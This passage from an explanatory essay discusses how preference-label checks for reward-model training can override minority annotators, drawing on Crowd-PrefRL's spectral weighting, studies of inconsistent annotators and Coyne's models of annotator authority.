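None of these labels is wrong. The overall false-flag rate is 11%, which might look acceptable to a developer who doesn't break it down by user. The threshold tests can make this worse if the trusted answers come from a majority vote, because the 40 labels then count as errors and flagging them counts as a success.

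Suppose each time the software asks again, there is a 10% chance that the user gives in and picks the drier clip. The new answer passes, so the software never asks about that pair again. If the user repeats the original answer, the check flags it again. After three rounds of questions, the user has changed about 11 of the 40 answers, and after five rounds about 16. Users who want a dry table aren't asked again, because the check accepted their answers the first time.

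If the developer retrains the ensemble after three rounds, about 15% of the labels on these pairs will favour speed, down from 20%. The models will then predict the majority's choice more confidently. The 10% rate is an assumption, but any rate above zero moves the labels in the same direction.

To avoid overriding a user who is right, the developer can ask about each label at most once and keep the second answer. The developer should also compare flag rates between users. If one person gets 43 flags and most others get three, the flags probably reflect a consistent difference, which could be a preference, a habit or a misunderstanding of the task. A short conversation about what the person is looking for would explain more than repeating all 43 comparisons.

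### Can crowd methods find the minority?

Another response is to identify groups of users and give each its own ensemble. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) does this with the Spectral Meta-Learner. Every user labels the same pairs, with answers recorded as +1 or −1. The method builds a matrix of the covariances between users' answers, and the matrix's leading eigenvector gives each user a weight. Users who tend to agree with the rest get high weights, and users who consistently oppose them can get negative ones.

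Chhan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated hopping robot with 15 simulated users, 11 who wanted it to move forward fast and four who wanted it to jump high. The weights separated the two groups. With 150 users, split 110 to 40, a clustering algorithm found two groups without being told how many to expect. The combined labels within each group had errors of about 1% for the minority and none for the majority. A developer could train an ensemble on each group's labels, so that the check compares each user with people who want the same thing.

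Minority users are harder to distinguish from careless ones when the groups agree on many pairs, as they do in the robot-arm example. Suppose 11 users want a dry table and four want speed, the groups agree on 60% of pairs, and each user chooses the first clip about half the time. The covariance between users is then 1 within a group and 0.2 between groups, and a minority user gets about 30% of a majority user's weight. Four careless users who also matched the majority 60% of the time, but with independent errors, would each get about 22%. With real data, 30% and 22% could be hard to tell apart.

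The low-weight users' answers are more informative than their weights. The four who want speed always agree with each other, while the careless ones agree only 52% of the time. But the method can show only that a minority is consistent, not that its reasons are good, because people who share a misunderstanding would also agree with each other. So would saboteurs, whom the technique's inventors had in mind when they called such a minority a "cartel".

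The method also requires every user to label every pair, whereas most preference datasets have only a few annotators per pair, and public ones often omit which annotator gave each answer. A single unusual user has nobody to form a group with. Chhan and colleagues tested only simulated users. Their groups also merged once the robot could satisfy both goals at once, but this does little harm because the two groups then gave the same answers.

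### Answers with no stable preference behind them

All of this assumes that the user has a preference to protect. Ghafouri and colleagues studied people's inconsistent ratings of the same exchange and argue that developers should test this assumption before deciding how to combine people's answers. They draw on survey research in which people gave opinions on subjects they had never considered, or formed an opinion from whatever the question brought to mind.

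In one dataset, people rated how harmful requests were from 0 to 100, and wording had a large effect on the ratings. On pairs of requests that meant the same thing, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Filtering by consistency therefore changes the values in the data as well as the amount of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering produces better reward models.

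One objection is that a better statistical model could account for the variation. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, a developer can treat this as a weak preference and train on a label of 0.75. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when people are weighing real considerations, but not when they have no preference or when their answer depends on which reply comes first.

If a user changes a flagged answer when comparing the pair again, the second answer may be no more meaningful than the first, so recording the pair as unsettled is safer than counting the change as a correction. A repeated answer is better evidence of a preference, but it doesn't show what the preference is about. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass consistency tests even if the developer meant "practical".

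### Who may overrule a label

Whether a developer may change a label that the user has confirmed depends on what the label is for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can hold some authority over how the system behaves, as members of a group that represents the public. The table applies these three roles to a flagged label.

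| View of the annotator | What to do if the user confirms a flagged label |
|---|---|
| Extends the designers' judgement | Overrule it if the designers disagree |
| Supplies evidence about a fact | Overrule it only on better evidence |
| Supplies evidence about a community's views | Keep it as one member's view |
| Holds authority | Keep it even if the designers disagree |

On the extension view, the ensemble should learn from answers the designers have confirmed, and a minority user's different taste is an error. Coyne classifies OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT as an example of this view, because the researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and chose annotators partly by how well they agreed with the researchers' answers.

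Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, let the HH-RLHF annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne classes as evidence. This complicates the many attempts to clean the dataset. A reward model can expose an obvious mistake, but the annotators had no official definition to violate, so a label that contradicts most reward models isn't necessarily wrong.

Coyne warns most strongly against mixing authority with extension. A company that recruits a representative group and then removes the outliers has kept the decision for itself, and may still present the result as the public's choice. An acceptance check that keeps questioning minority answers until people change them can have the same effect, even if no one intends it.

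Authority in Coyne's sense belongs to representative groups, not to a single annotator. But someone training a robot for their own kitchen has a simpler claim to decide how it should behave, because the kitchen is theirs. If they would rather have a few drops of water on the table than a long wait, the majority's preference is no reason to correct their label.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing a suitable view for each, such as evidence for factual accuracy and authority for political controversy. Kazantzidis and colleagues already ask about safety separately from preference in their driving system. For the robot arm, the software could ask whether any water spilled and, separately, which clip the user prefers. A second reviewer with a better camera angle can correct the answer about the spill, but the user should have the final say on the preference.
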